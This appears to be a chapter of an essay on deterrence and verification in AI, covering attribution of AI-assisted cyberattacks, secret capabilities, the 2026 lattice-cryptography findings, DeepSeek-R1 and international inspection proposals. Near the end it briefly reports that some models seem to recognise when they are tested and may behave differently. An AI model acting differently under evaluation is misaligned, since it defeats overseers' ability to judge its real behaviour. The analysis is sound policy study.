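Anthropic could investigate the 2025 campaign because Claude is a hosted model. It runs on computers that the provider controls, so the provider can examine users' requests, see when they arrive and connect them to accounts. No one was in a comparable position to observe the attackers when NotPetya spread. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company says it shared intelligence about them with authorities where appropriate.

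If the attacker uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters can be downloaded and run without its developer's knowledge, the developer cannot observe the attack. The NCSC named cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access to hosted models as the two causes of the rise in attacks. When a user goes through a reseller, the provider may see the requests but not know who is sending them.

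The difference can affect whether deterrence holds. Suppose ordinary investigators identify an attacker half the time, and the provider of a hosted model independently identifies 60 per cent of those who use it to attack. The chance that at least one of them identifies the attacker is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 80 per cent. If the attacker uses an open-weight model, the chance is only 50 per cent. If p is 1, r is 0.5, C is 100 and G is 30, the expected punishment is 40 for an attacker using the hosted model and 25 for one using the open-weight model. Only the first exceeds G, so only the attacker using the hosted model is deterred.

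An attacker who understands this will choose the open model if it is good enough for the job. Providers will therefore tend to catch people who are careless, who need the best available model or who do not fear exposure. The bans and published cases show that providers can identify some attackers, but are a poor guide to the chance of catching a cautious government.

A provider's nationality can also affect whether it reports an attack and who believes it. A state with its own AI industry could run its attacks through a domestic company, which would have good reason not to report them. An American company's accusation against China may persuade Washington more easily than Beijing or a neutral government. These problems matter more for weaker victims. A small state is unlikely to have many investigators or a major AI company of its own, so it may have to rely on a foreign firm to identify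 the attacker, and on that firm's government to allow the disclosure.

### Knowing that an attack happened

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages or that they were connected.

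It was natural to suspect an attack, because so many important systems had failed within a week while attacks by AI agents were increasing. But large computer systems also fail for ordinary reasons. One was indirectly linked to AI, because organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had discovered, and hasty repairs can cause faults. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such a repair. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the disruptions to technical problems, but that the Agriculture Department, which was also affected, had suffered a cybersecurity incident.

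When a computer network fails, investigators may need days to establish whether anyone attacked it. A government that retaliated before they finished could punish another country for a failure caused by a faulty repair. A nuclear explosion leaves no comparable doubt. Even the faint signal near Lop Nur in 2020 was ambiguous only because the possible test was tiny and underground.

Iran made the opposite mistake at Natanz, its uranium enrichment plant, where a computer worm called Stuxnet made centrifuges malfunction for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers discovered the worm after it had spread to computers around the world, where it did no damage because its makers had designed it for conditions at Natanz. The United States and Israel were behind the attack, but Iran had nobody to retaliate against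 while it thought the malfunctions had other causes.

Stuxnet also shows a limit of Lindsay's argument. Serious damage draws investigators only if the victim recognises it as an attack, and the victim may mistake slow damage for wear or incompetence. Martin reports that the AI agents of late 2026, by contrast, made so much noise on a network that defenders could easily detect them, although the NCSC warned that this might change if future tools put more emphasis on stealth.

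## Advantages that are lost when shown: submarine tracking, stealth and the 2026 cryptography results

Stuxnet could damage Iran's centrifuges only while Iran did not know about it, so it could not also have deterred Iran. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* satirizes this problem. After a rogue American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, the Soviet ambassador reveals that his country has a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the attack goes ahead. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that the machine could have prevented the attack only if the Soviet Union had told the world about it.

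The Soviet Union in the film could have announced its machine without making it any less destructive. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes real weapons, called clandestine capabilities, that work only while the adversary does not know how they work, or that they exist. A new tank, by contrast, is still useful after the enemy learns about it. The United States has allegedly developed cyber and electronic techniques for disabling North Korean missiles before launch, and North Korea could repair the flaws they exploit if it understood them. Missile submarines fall in between, because their owner can reveal that they exist as long as it hides where they are.

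### Concealing, claiming and proving

A government can conceal a clandestine capability, claim to have it or prove that it does. Rivals will not fear a capability they have never heard of. They may not believe a claim without proof, because states have reasons to exaggerate, as Fearon pointed out. A demonstration would convince them, but it might also teach them how to defend themselves.

Suppose a state has a cyber weapon that could shut down a rival's power grid through a flaw the rival has not noticed. In the inequality p × q × r × C > G, let the harm C be 100, the rival's gain from attacking G be 20, the chance of retaliation be 0.5, and the chance of identifying the attacker be 1. The rival is then deterred only if it believes the weapon has more than a 40 per cent chance of working. If the state only claims to have the weapon, and the rival puts that chance at 30 per cent, the expected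 punishment is 15 and the threat fails. A convincing demonstration might raise the chance to 95 per cent and the expected punishment to 47.5. But if the rival then repairs most of the flaw and C drops to 20, the expected punishment falls to 9.5 and the rival is no longer deterred.

A nuclear test uses up one bomb and leaves the others as dangerous as before, because a city cannot fix its vulnerability to them. Revealing a software flaw, by contrast, can disable every weapon that relies on it, because defenders can then fix the flaw.

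### Submarine tracking and the spy ring

In the 1960s, the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines. Early Soviet missiles had such short ranges that the submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast (Holmes 2020, *Article Review 145*, reviewing an article by Green and Long). If the Navy could follow them, it might be able to sink them before they fired, which would remove an important part of the Soviet second strike.

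American leaders kept this ability secret because they feared that the Soviet Union would respond by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually passed the secret to Moscow, and the Soviet Union did make them quieter. The United States needed years to recover even some of its ability to track them. Soviet submarines also began to operate in "bastions", areas close to home where aircraft, shore-based missiles and surface ships could protect them. Longer-range missiles made this move possible, and Holmes attributes it partly to better Western submarine hunting and partly to a long-standing Soviet preference for defence.

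While the secret lasted, it gave the United States an advantage in a possible war but no influence in peacetime. Soviet leaders who thought their submarines were safe had no reason to act more cautiously. The secrecy may have made war more likely, because the two governments could have had very different expectations of how a war would go, as Russia and Japan did in 1904.

Like Vanunu's leak, the spy ring's evidence was more convincing than a boast would have been. It gave Soviet leaders reason to believe that their submarines were vulnerable, but it also helped them fix the problem.

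### When to reveal a secret

Green and Long advise governments to keep a capability secret if it would be hard to replace and easy for the adversary to counter.

One example is Canopy Wing, an electronic warfare programme that, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could apparently fix the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, and may have done so for its nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. If the programme was real, announcing it would have sacrificed a large wartime advantage for a brief political one.

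The United States made the opposite choice in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, Flight 007, and lied about how it happened. The Reagan administration released intercepted radio conversations from the Soviet air defence forces to expose the lie. This revealed that Americans could listen to low-level voice traffic, a useful but hardly unique ability. The Soviet Union would have found it expensive to change its procedures and encryption, and Green and Long think its slow and politically powerful air defence forces would have resisted a major overhaul.

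*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) turns this advice into a prediction about how states behave in long peacetime rivalries. It predicts that states will signal a secret capability more often when something else could do the same job and when it is unclear whether the adversary could counter it. According to Holmes, Green and Long think earlier scholars paid too much attention to crises and wars, when secrecy is most valuable. In peacetime, a display of strength can also attract allies and discourage rivals, which may be worth some loss of military advantage.

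### Showing what stealth could do

Some governments have tried to avoid the choice by showing what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft, which reflect very little radar energy back to the receiver. A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the plane's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the plane reflects radar. If designers cut the cross-section by a factor of 10,000, a radar that detected the plane at 400 kilometres will detect it only at 40. An air force can learn about this effect without learning which shapes, materials and radar frequencies matter.

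French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, secret papers showing what Western technology the Soviet KGB was trying to steal. The United States allegedly used it to design false information that Soviet agents would want. In 1986 an American air force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was looking for information on stealth. One of the main CIA planners of the deception later claimed, citing unclassified sources, that the Pentagon had planted misleading details about stealth aircraft and other weapons.

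Green and Long believe that the false details came mixed with enough truth to convince Moscow that stealth was real. In 1988 the CIA concluded that what the Soviet Union knew about stealth had helped it anticipate the threat and possibly focus its research, but the agency had no evidence of a working countermeasure. This fits their account, although much of the deception story is still only alleged, and the CIA might have missed a secret Soviet programme. Green and Long say only that the approach may have strengthened deterrence.

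Holmes also recommends showing what a weapon can do without revealing the equipment behind it. For example, a navy could convince others that it can hit ships from a certain distance without disclosing how its missile finds them. But an impressive appearance may have little to do with quality. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed in the 1970s that Soviet warships looked formidable because their missiles, guns and antennas crowded the upper decks. American ships had far better technology but looked weaker because their missiles were inside the hull.

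### Copying and confusion

A rival that learns about a capability may copy it as well as defend against it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discussed this risk of diffusion, the spread of technology to other states, in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long. This risk complicates the rule about revealing what the adversary will be slow to counter, because a capability that is hard to counter is also especially worth copying. The Soviet air defence forces might have been slow to change their radios, but a third country could have learned from the American release that such intercepts were possible and started collecting its own.

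Secrecy also makes a capability harder for its owner to use. The Pentagon protects many programmes by limiting knowledge of each to a short list of people. Even in classified war games, many players cannot see the details and must assume that a secret weapon exists and will work. One American war-gamer called this "magic pixie dust". Very few officials know about all the programmes, and those who do are usually too senior and busy to plan how to combine them or decide which to reveal.

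Crews may also never practise with a very secret weapon under realistic conditions, so it may perform badly or fail completely. Green and Long concentrate on what the adversary doesn't know, but Holmes argues that the owner may also be wrong about whether the weapon works. A programme like Canopy Wing would have been particularly hard to check, because a full trial against Soviet command systems could have exposed it.

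### What Anthropic published on lattices

In 2026, AI models began finding weaknesses in cryptography, which depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, which protects much of the internet, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to give a known number. A large enough quantum computer could solve this problem. Nobody has built one yet, but an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them when someone does. Governments are therefore adopting post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers.

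The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved several post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM for creating encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. These two rely on versions of a problem called learning with errors. In its basic form,

b = As + e

where s is a secret list of hundreds of numbers, A is a public table of numbers, and e is a list of small random errors. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. Without the errors, anyone could use school algebra to find s from A and b. With them, an attacker has to find which point in a many-dimensional grid, called a lattice, lies closest to b.

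ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep keys short by building the table A from blocks in which the first row determines all the others. An attacker might be able to exploit this pattern. Unstructured lattices avoid it but are less efficient.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. One describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern in structured lattices. Its running time grows much more slowly with the block size, n, than cryptographers had expected, at a rate called quasi-polynomial. For example, when n doubles from 256 to 512, a quasi-polynomial attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps grows from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps, which is about 130,000 times longer, while an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps becomes 2²⁵⁶ times longer.

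The second formula leaves out the number of blocks, k, and including it makes the exponent in Anthropic's algorithm much larger. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the first statement from the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take the algorithm far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break. That threshold is about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Older attacks are much faster but still far from practical. Both standards also reach higher security levels by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, so they do not depend on the kind of growth that the new algorithm undermines.

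The panel reported that Anthropic had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. But Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

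The panel expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether it will ever become practical. It recommended that organisations continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they can, combine methods based on different mathematics, and make each method easy to replace. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them much faster. NIST has also selected HQC, which is based on different mathematics, as a backup standard.

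### Discoveries that remain unpublished

Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also published a list of older methods to remove, some of which secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies. The NSA does not say in the guidance that anyone has broken these methods, and none of them was approved for those networks, so the list does not reveal what the AI companies found.

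At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice results, but on 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that they meant a different discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him calling it "new" and "valid". He said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, but he would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

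On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses, according to Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026). The companies would not publish their methods and would switch their own systems by mid-2027, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). Chan's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that Google, Amazon and Apple joined the two companies in backing the government's call to upgrade.

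Outsiders therefore know that the weaknesses exist and who found them, but not which algorithms they affect or how much work an attack would take. Warnings without details had already caused confusion. On 3 December, before the companies' statement, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). The security expert Bruce Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new (Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

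The companies' decision to switch their own systems is stronger evidence than their statements, because changing encryption is expensive. In Fearon's terms it is a costly signal, but an imperfect one, because the companies already had another reason to switch. Future quantum computers would threaten the same older systems.

### A proof as a demonstration

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed these findings so that others could protect themselves, and neither company presented them as a threat. Comparing the findings with secret weapons is only an analogy, but a government with similar AI and less friendly intentions would face the choice that Green and Long describe.

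Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A rival government could run the check on its own machines without trusting Anthropic or having access to the model. It would also have to confirm that the formal statement of each result matches the claim in the paper. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic used AI models for this comparison. A rival could repeat it with its own experts.

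A proof can therefore be a clearer demonstration than a nuclear test. A rival can check whether a proof is correct, while seismologists' estimates of the yield of North Korea's 2017 explosion still differ several-fold. The rival also does not need to trust the developer's account of the conditions, as it might with a score on an AI test. However, the proof does not show how much people helped the AI, how long the work took or how many other results the developer is withholding.

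Publishing a proof reveals the result. Anthropic lost no practical weapon by publishing its attack, which would take far too long to run. But if a government published a fast way to break RSA, everyone would have the method, including states that might use it against that government's own systems.

Anyone with a secret method for factoring large numbers could prove they had it without showing how it worked. A rival could choose a large number, ask for its prime factors, and check the answer by multiplying them. Trial and error is enough to factor a small number such as 8,051 into 83 and 97, but no publicly known method can factor the numbers used in strong RSA keys on today's computers, so a correct answer would demonstrate the ability. The United States apparently did something similar with stealth, showing that it had the technology while hiding how it worked.

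Revealing a capability while hiding how it works is less effective for encryption, because a rival can defend against the attack without understanding it. Soviet engineers needed to know how stealth worked before they could design a radar to defeat it, but a government that learns someone can break RSA only has to stop using RSA. Even the vague warnings of December 2026 gave every government, friendly or not, a reason to replace its older encryption.

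Replacing older cryptography is slow, however, which under Green and Long's rule is a reason to reveal the ability to break it. President Trump's June 2026 order gives American agencies until 2030 to move the keys of their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. A state that proved it could break the older methods might therefore keep some of its advantage for years. It could also still read messages it had already recorded, because those would still have the old encryption.

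### How long a secret lasts

The lattice results stayed secret only briefly, even among people who meant to publish them. Anthropic shared drafts with several cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Rumours spread over the next two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the cryptographers had announced their review group by 29 November. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) treats the episode as a case for sometimes waiting to communicate.

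Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, tried to prove that he knew about the main paper without revealing what it was. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's account of what happened. Hoskinson posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title, a short code that anyone can calculate from the title but nobody can directly turn back into it. He could later publish the title to show that he had known it when he posted the hash. But Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Claude Fable, to generate plausible titles until one of the titles produced the same hash.

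Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random number to the title before calculating the code, which would have left too many possibilities to guess. A government could publish a code for a secret discovery in the same way, but rivals could check it only after the government revealed the discovery. Until then, the code would be little better as evidence than an unsupported claim.

Others may also make the same discovery independently. The NSA referred to disclosures from more than one company, and both Anthropic and OpenAI said their models had found weaknesses. If a rival had a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the same weakness, there would be about a 29 per cent chance (0.95²⁴) that it still had not found it after two years. The faster AI spreads, the less a government gains by hiding what its own models find, though it can still gain a great deal before others find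 the same weaknesses.

A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by demonstrating its model's ability in a harmless area. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a well-known logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Such a result shows rivals that the model can do exceptional mathematics, and they may suspect that it has also found weaknesses in encryption. But they cannot tell whether the developer has a usable weapon, and a result that seems harmless may later help attackers. By the end of November, the review group had mentioned slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that used OpenAI's refutation and could run on ordinary computers.

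This kind of display favours states with many discoveries, because they can reveal one and still have others. A weaker state that revealed the only serious flaw it had found in its rival's encryption would have nothing left to threaten with once the rival changed its systems. If it kept the flaw secret, it could read the rival's messages or forge the rival's software signatures, but the rival would have no more reason than before to leave the weaker state alone.

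## Measuring a rival's AI from outside: the surprise of DeepSeek-R1

A government can hide an AI discovery more easily than it can hide the thousands of chips and the electricity that large AI models need, so outsiders judge a rival's AI partly from this physical evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many of them with its R1 model, although it had published much of the relevant information weeks earlier.

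### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, then little known in the West, released R1, an open-weight model that was good at mathematics and programming. Within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. On 27 January Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in value as its shares fell almost 17 per cent, according to *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025). President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American companies (*DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says*, DW, 2025).

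The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, noted that some observers had expected Chinese companies to be far behind by the time DeepSeek released R1. R1 seemed to rival the best American models at a tiny fraction of the cost.

DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Most of the training took less than two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips.

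DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 mainly by setting it problems and rewarding correct answers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported in September 2025 that this step had cost only $294,000. That matches the chip time given in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An experimental version used 512 chips for about 198 hours, R1 itself used the same number for about 80 hours, and preparing examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or about $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour.

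The V3 report described the cheap training run in December 2024, a month before investors panicked over it.

### First reactions that did not last

The $5.6 million covered one training run and left out all the earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's report plainly stated, but many people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. Researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, which some commentators had dismissed as Chinese propaganda.

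Many also concluded that export controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. The policy analysts Heim and Huang thought it was too early to judge the controls, because effective restrictions had begun only in October 2023.

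The delay came from a mistake about Nvidia. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. According to CSIS, officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that fell below one of the limits, which would leave Chinese buyers with a model from 2017. They did not realise that Nvidia could blow fuses on a finished chip to slow its connections without reducing its processing power. Nvidia soon had one legal chip made this way and another, the H800, that needed only minor redesign. The American government misjudged what an American company could sell, which should have been easier to find out than what a Chinese laboratory was doing with the chips.

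Investors had feared that efficient models would reduce demand for chips. An article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reports that spending held steady throughout 2025 and that a shortage of computing power limited DeepSeek. DeepSeek delayed its next model, R2, after having trouble training it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

R1's efficiency was less surprising than it looked. The research institute Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms were improving efficiency about threefold each year, and CSIS found that DeepSeek's results fitted the existing trend. The main surprise was that the advance came from a Chinese laboratory whose researchers had apparently trained almost entirely in China. An analyst who tracked Chinese talent through American universities would have missed most of them.

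### What outsiders can see

The Financial Times had reported that High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, when only four other companies in China had as many. Nvidia also disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year when the H800 was legal there, though some of those sales were of chips unrelated to AI. Outsiders could therefore have known that DeepSeek had substantial resources.

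Outside analysts still could not agree on how many chips DeepSeek had. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, including at least 10,000 H100s, a type that was never legal to sell to China. DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any H100s, as Fearon's account of private information predicts. Its published designs provide some independent evidence that it used many H800s, because many of its techniques work around slow connections between chips, the H800's main weakness. But the designs cannot rule out a second stock of better chips.

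Large data centres are visible from above and need a lot of power. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, enough for a small city. Job advertisements and research papers can show what a company is working on, and a released model shows what the company could do by the release date.

Algorithms are much harder to observe. CSIS reports that American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them secret, so DeepSeek could not have known exactly how far ahead those companies were. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, and researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that R1 had been trained on their models' output. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. One reviewer of its paper found the denial plausible but could not be completely sure.

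Outsiders also cannot see models that a company has not released, such as the ones that found the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026. Military uses are hard to see too, because a model that writes office software can also serve a defence ministry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies. A rival may overestimate such links as easily as it may miss them. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

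### How quickly a chip count goes out of date

Nuclear monitors faced a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that a state can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory, so monitors have long concentrated on the production of uranium and plutonium, which is much easier to detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds several that would control AI chips in the same way. They would count compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Like a treaty counting rule, this replaces something invisible with something an inspector can see.

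Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40 per cent of that speed from them for 90 days. The total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, the need halves three times in two years, and 12,500 chips can then do the same job in the same 90 days.

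Published estimates of the halving time vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a two- to sixfold improvement each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

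| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 12,500 |
| Tadepalli, central figure | 2.7-fold | 13,800 |
| Tadepalli, range | 1.8- to 6.3-fold | 31,000 to 2,500 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 25,000 to 2,800 |
| Ho and colleagues, central figure | 6-fold | 2,800 |
| Ho and colleagues, range | 1- to 50-fold | 100,000 to 40 |

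The range in the last row is so wide because Ho and colleagues first had to estimate how much models improve from extra compute alone. They had only three suitable model families for this, all made by Meta. One family implies a fourfold yearly gain and another about twentyfold.

A smooth halving is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer design that modern language models use. It also finds much smaller gains in small training runs. At 10¹⁶ operations, efficiency may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, a halving time of about 28 months. A run of that size is tiny by current standards, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a state with few chips benefits as much from new algorithms as a state with many.

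The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by half every eight months, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink this way. An inspector who set a limit of 100,000 chips would have to keep lowering it without knowing how fast to do so.

### Whether a benchmark is like a nuclear test

Researchers can test a model directly, rather than guess its ability from chips, by scoring it on standard sets of problems called benchmarks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, instead estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months for the best models.

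Estimates of a rival's AI capability depend heavily on who runs the test and how. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. On a public mathematics contest, V4 scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On CAISI's private test of converting programs between programming languages, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent respectively.

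CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its private questions could not have leaked into V4's training, so CAISI can trust the scores on them more, but those scores are harder for China to check. Testers may also get higher scores by trying harder to draw out a model's abilities. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, the surrounding software and the amount of text the model may produce.

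Public benchmarks also become too easy within months or years. Ho and colleagues model a score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. With a at 5, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 99.3 per cent and a model 1.5 units above scores 99.9. Half a unit is nearly a year of progress for the best models, but the test can barely detect it. By combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, the researchers could still place 179 models on a single scale.

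Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. If they then behave differently, their test scores may be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

A Norwegian seismometer can record a nuclear explosion without the tester's consent, but outsiders can test a company's model only if the company gives them access. An open-weight release comes closest to a public nuclear test, because any government can download the model and try it as often as it likes. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper, told Science News that the company "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). Unlike a nuclear test, which does not give other countries a bomb, an open-weight release gives rivals the model itself. It also shows only the minimum its developer can do, since the developer may have kept a better model private.

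### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since October 2026 some outsiders have had much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

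These evaluators can examine models before release, which no satellite can do. But a foreign government sees only what the evaluators publish. It did not choose them, cannot send them to examine anything else, and cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a dangerous ability. Under New START, by contrast, Russia's own inspectors picked the American missile they wanted to see. The companies also agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, and the access covers the companies' own work, not what a military later does with a model. A report that a model is dangerous might still persuade foreign governments, because the company would rather not have it published.

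### Proposals for international inspection

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how rival states might check each other. Inspectors would have to establish that a state's declared AI work was what it claimed, that its known data centres were running nothing else, and that it had no hidden ones. The proposal covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so that smaller users keep their privacy.

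It has six layers, which the researchers consider largely independent. Chips could keep secure records of their own activity, devices on the cables could monitor data passing between chips, and sensors could measure a data centre's power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

Besides using the sensors, inspectors could check a sample of the declared work by repeating part of a training run on chips that both sides trust and comparing the results. If the power readings implied 3 × 10²⁶ operations but the declared runs added up to only 2 × 10²⁶, the state would have to explain the undeclared third.

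Baker and colleagues think such a system is possible but warn that the chip and sensor layers can probably be evaded until engineers solve several open problems. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner. If each had an even chance of exposing a violation, independent of the others, at least one would expose it seven times in eight. But a government that controls its researchers tightly could weaken all three at once, so the real chance may be much lower.

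The proposal's scope may also become outdated. V3 was trained on 2,048 chips in less than two months, which is near the lower edge of that scope. The R1 step used 512 chips for about 12 days, which is well below it. If the number of chips required halved every eight months, the 100,000 in the example would fall to about 1,600 after four years.

Fujimoto and Benz compare assessing AI with a problem inspectors faced under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked like it. Inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No similar instrument can establish whether an AI system is dangerous. Researchers are trying to work out what a model's internal calculations mean, but their methods do not yet produce conclusions that all experts would accept.

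### Why absence is hard to prove

Proving that a model lacks an ability is harder than proving that it has one. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a network 300 times and it fails every time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who tried 500 times would have a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation also assumes that the attacker has no better tools or instructions than the testers did.

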